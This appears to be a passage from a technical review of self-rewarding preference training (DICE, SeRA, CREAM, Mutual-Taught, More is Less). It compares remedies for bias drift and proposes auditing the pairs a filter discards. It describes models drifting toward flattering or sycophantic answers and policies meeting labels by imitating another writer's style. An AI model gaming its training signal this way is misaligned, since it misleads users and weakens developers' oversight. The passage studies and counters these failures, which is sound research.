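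Chen and colleagues' bootstrapping method, DICE, mixes the newly labelled pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset, a technique called experience replay. The original labels don't depend on the current policy, so they can contradict it. The researchers call these labels human preference data, but they come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The experiment therefore didn't test the replay of human labels.

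The two models tested, Zephyr (based on Mistral) and a version of Llama 3, had already been through one round of DPO on UltraFeedback. In each further round, the policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training used 9,600 pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama.

Most of the gain did not depend on replay. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, for different shares of original pairs in the mix.

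| Share of original pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 39.1 |
| 10% | – | – | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

Without replay, Zephyr still gained 6.2 of the 8.0 points and Llama 8.7 of the 9.4. On Arena-Hard, the best mix made no difference for Llama, and its 0.8-point lead for Zephyr is within the margin of error. Zephyr also did worse with a quarter of original pairs than with none, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

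Replay may matter more in later rounds. After one round, Zephyr's win rate was 19.0% with replay and 18.9% without it. A second round with replay added 1.7 points. The table seems to give each mix's better round, because the 13.4% for original pairs alone is a first-round score. If so, a second round without replay brought no gain.

Replay didn't keep the loop stable for long. In a third round, the DICE models fell back to 14.0% and 20.6%, close to where they had started. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

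Replay also risks overfitting. DICE uses each round's starting policy as the new reference model, which resets every reward gap to zero. An old pair then gets a weight of 0.5 again, however well the policy has learned it. When Zephyr trained on only the original pairs with this reset, its win rate fell from 13.4% after one round to 4.6% after two. New outside labels would reduce this risk but cost more.

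### A penalty for a known bias

Chen and colleagues measured only length bias. The next table gives first-round results for Zephyr with and without DICE's per-character penalty. The standard setting is the penalty that nearly equalised the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.

| Original pairs in the mix | Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
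| None | None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| None | Standard | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| None | Double | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
| Half | Standard | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| Half | Double | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

Replay alone did not shorten the answers. The standard penalty shortened them by 18% without replay and by 29% with it. Doubling the penalty made the answers much shorter but also worse, so the method needs careful tuning. A developer must also know about a bias before penalising it, and few biases are as easy to measure as length in characters.

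When half the data came from the original pairs, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.1 points but lowered the raw win rate by 1.4 points. A developer who tracked only the raw rate would have rejected a change that reduced a bias.

### Blending the scores from two rounds

To rely less on the latest policy's scores, Ko and colleagues blend them with scores from the round before. From the third round of SeRA, the reward for a response is

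$$r_t=(1-\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}+\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y\mid x)},$$

where π_{t−1} is the latest policy and γ, usually 0.3, is the weight on the older score. Suppose the latest round made a flattering response more likely by 10 nats, after the round before had made it less likely by 5. The blended reward is 5.5 instead of 10. If both rounds made it more likely by 10 nats, the blend is still 10, so blending dampens a sudden change but not a steady drift.

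The trial ran for three rounds, so blending was used only once. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, weights of 0.1 to 0.5 on the older score gave better win rates than weights of 0.7 or 0.9, though all the results were within about 2.5 points of one another. At the usual weight of 0.3, blending replaced only about 3% of the selected pairs, so it could not have restored many corrections. Blending adds little compute, since it needs only the likelihoods from one more saved checkpoint, but Ko and colleagues did not test whether it reduces any particular bias.

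The SeRA paper tests how its basic rule, keeping pairs with large margins, affects one bias. After training on those pairs, TinyLlama's implicit rewards were less correlated with response length than after training on all pairs. This is evidence that selection by a model's own scores can weaken a bias in the rewards it assigns, but it is not evidence about the length of the answers the model writes.

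SeRA also gives some support for mixing data sources. Training on a mixture of original pairs and the policy's own pairs gave higher win rates than training on either alone. Adding more of the policy's own pairs helped until there were twice as many as in the original dataset, but the win rate dropped slightly at three times as many. Ko and colleagues suggest that model bias or repetitive data could explain the drop.

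### Learning less from rankings that change

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between rounds as a warning that labels are unreliable. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and both the current model and the previous one rank them by implicit reward. Five responses form ten pairs. If the two models put seven of those pairs in the same order, the consistency for that prompt is 0.7. The method averages this over all prompts to get a single number, C, and trains on the best and worst response to each prompt with the loss

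$$\mathcal L=-C\log\sigma(g)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-g).$$

The second term trains on the same pair with its label reversed. The derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − C, so the gradient is zero when σ(g) equals C. At C = 0.92, this happens at a gap of about 2.4, whereas plain DPO would keep widening the gap.

In the longest test, Llama 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then five rounds of preference training on its own labels. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

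| Rounds of preference training | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

CREAM prevented the collapse, although its accuracy also slipped after the third round. Simpler changes helped less over two rounds. Accuracy reached 81.3% when the DPO loss had a quarter of its usual weight, and 81.8% with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

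Rankings can be consistent and still wrong. Consistency rose to 0.92 in the second round, but the model ranked at most 70% of test pairs correctly. If a model ranks flattering answers higher in every round, its rankings agree and CREAM trains on them at nearly full strength. C is also an average over all prompts, so it can't identify a topic on which the model is unreliable. A version with a separate value for each prompt did slightly worse, at 82.2% after two rounds.

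It is also unclear whether the method works for the reason the paper gives. The paper reports an average consistency (C) of 0.39 for the first round's training data. When C is below 0.5, the loss favours the reversed labels, yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Part of the benefit may come from preventing large gaps of any kind, which would stabilise training without making the labels more accurate.

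### Why an outside scorer can share the blind spot

A developer could instead have a different model score the data. This helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and capable models often make the same ones. They learn from much of the same text, and their preference training may use the same public datasets or labels from the same commercial model. If two scorers each rank 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, the second would repeat 20% of the first one's mistakes. If κ, the measure of overlap between models' errors described earlier, is instead 0.5, it would repeat 60%.

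An outside scorer may not be more accurate either. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the two responses in each of 500 pairs written by Zephyr. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on a different set of 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. GPT-4o has its own biases, so agreement with it is only a rough guide to accuracy.

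An outside reward model seems to help most when the policy is bad at scoring. Wang, He and colleagues also ran the loop with an outside reward model, whose scores they improved using the correct answers to the training questions. After two rounds, Llama 2 averaged 59.4% with the outside model, 50.5% with CREAM and 40.1% with plain self-rewarding. For the stronger Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside model, averaging 83.4% against 82.1%.

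A fixed reward model can also become less reliable as the policy writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains the reward model after each policy update, using pairs in which the updated policy's response is treated as better than the old policy's. With Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate reached 54.1% after two rounds, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model.

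This adaptation could reopen the loop. If an update makes the policy more flattering, the reward model learns that the more flattering response is better. The method drops pairs where the reward model strongly prefers the old response, on the grounds that the assumed label is probably wrong. But those pairs are also the clearest evidence that an update made the policy worse. Shi and colleagues measured win rates and the reward model's accuracy, which might not reveal this bias.

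### Responses written by other models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy's own responses are a riskier source of safety training data than those of stronger models. They built preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in several ways and used them to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from a standard test. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the average and range of the attack success rate across the six models.

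| Source of the preference pairs | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Existing pairs, labelled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Responses from six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, policy's own rejected | 54% | 30–66% |
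| Larger open model's response chosen, policy's own rejected | 55% | 33–69% |
| Response preferred by people chosen, policy's own rejected | 57% | 31–69% |

For every model, the policy's own responses gave the lowest rate. The worst three methods paired the policy's responses with another writer's and always labelled the policy's own as rejected. A policy can satisfy such labels by imitating the other writer's style. A simple classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the policy's almost perfectly, and the training loss fell close to zero within a few steps, which supports this explanation. Matching the responses for length, formatting or relevance did not solve the problem, so the harmful cue is still unknown. The result resembles the rise in sycophancy when OLMo 3 learned from pairs labelled by which model had written them.

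The experiment compares who writes the responses. In the safest method, the policy wrote them and a separate reward model ranked them, so the result doesn't support self-scoring. When a reward model also ranked the responses from 11 models, much of the gap disappeared. Labelling pairs by their source therefore seems to do more harm than including other models' writing.

The ranking also depends on how safety is measured. A cruder test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. For all six models, training on responses from 11 models was at least as safe by this test as training on the policy's own responses. GPT-4o's ratings probably reflect actual harm more accurately, since an answer can be safe without containing a stock refusal. Average scores on five general tests hardly differed between sources, so those tests would not have revealed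 the safety problem.

### Which remedies have reduced a bias

The table separates the effect on general performance from the effect on a specific problem.

| Remedy | General performance | Specific bias or safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of original pairs | Small gain in win rate | No reduction in length by itself |
| Length penalty | Higher length-controlled win rate | Shorter answers |
| Blending scores from two rounds | Small differences in win rate | No measurement |
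| CREAM | Prevented a collapse in accuracy | No measurement |
| Retraining the reward model | Higher win rate | No measurement |
| Own responses with an outside reward model | About the same | Fewer harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o |

In the multi-round experiments, restarting from the original model mostly stopped planted traits from growing under DPO, and rejection sampling limited the political drift in news articles. As with the length penalty, the researchers had chosen beforehand which bias to track in each test.

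### Auditing what the filter discards

A developer could look for other biases by auditing the data the scorer rejects. The procedure below is an inference from the evidence on filtering and active learning, and none of the studies above tested it.

The developer first logs every score, along with the checkpoint that produced it, the pair's topic and source, and whether the filter kept the pair. The log should include the four log-likelihoods as well as the reward gap, because the gap mostly leaves out biases that predate preference training. These few numbers per pair take very little storage.

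The developer keeps a random share of the pairs regardless of their scores. Suppose a filter would discard 30,000 of 100,000 pairs, and the developer exempts a random 5% of all pairs from filtering. About 1,500 of those 30,000 pairs stay in the training data. If half of the 1,500 have wrong labels, they add about 750 errors, or about 1% of the 71,500 training pairs. If 300 of the 30,000 pairs would have corrected a rare bias, only about 15 of them stay, which may be too few to correct it. But every pair has a known chance of selection, so the developer can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate what the full dataset contained.

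Finally, people label a sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the original labels or the scores. Suppose that they check a random 300 of the 30,000 and find none that would correct a particular bias. If a share p of the discarded pairs were corrective in this way, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

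The discarded data could therefore still contain up to about 300 such pairs. If the original dataset had only 350 pairs about this bias, the filter may have removed most of the evidence even though the audit found nothing. Labelling mistakes raise the bound, to about 370 pairs if people recognise a corrective pair only 80% of the time.

Sampling by topic gives much tighter limits. If 600 of the discarded pairs concern medical claims, a random sample of 300 from all the discarded data would include about six of them. If people instead check 150 of the 600 and find no corrections, at most about 10 corrections are likely to remain in that group. Checking 150 pairs in each of 20 topics takes 3,000 labels, which would cost about $2,000 at the $0.67 per human comparison that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated. Expert labels would cost more.

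The developer should also sample by labeller group, such as by language or background, where the dataset records it. People from each group should help check its pairs, since minority preferences can look like labelling mistakes. In a closed loop, the developer needs to repeat the audit each round, because the updated scorer may discard different pairs. A rising share of corrections among the discarded pairs on one topic would be an early sign of drift.

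An audit of discarded pairs can't find a good response that the policy never wrote. For some prompts, the developer could collect human-written answers and check how the scorer ranks them against the policy's own. If the developer uses these answers only for measurement, the policy can't learn to imitate their style as a shortcut.
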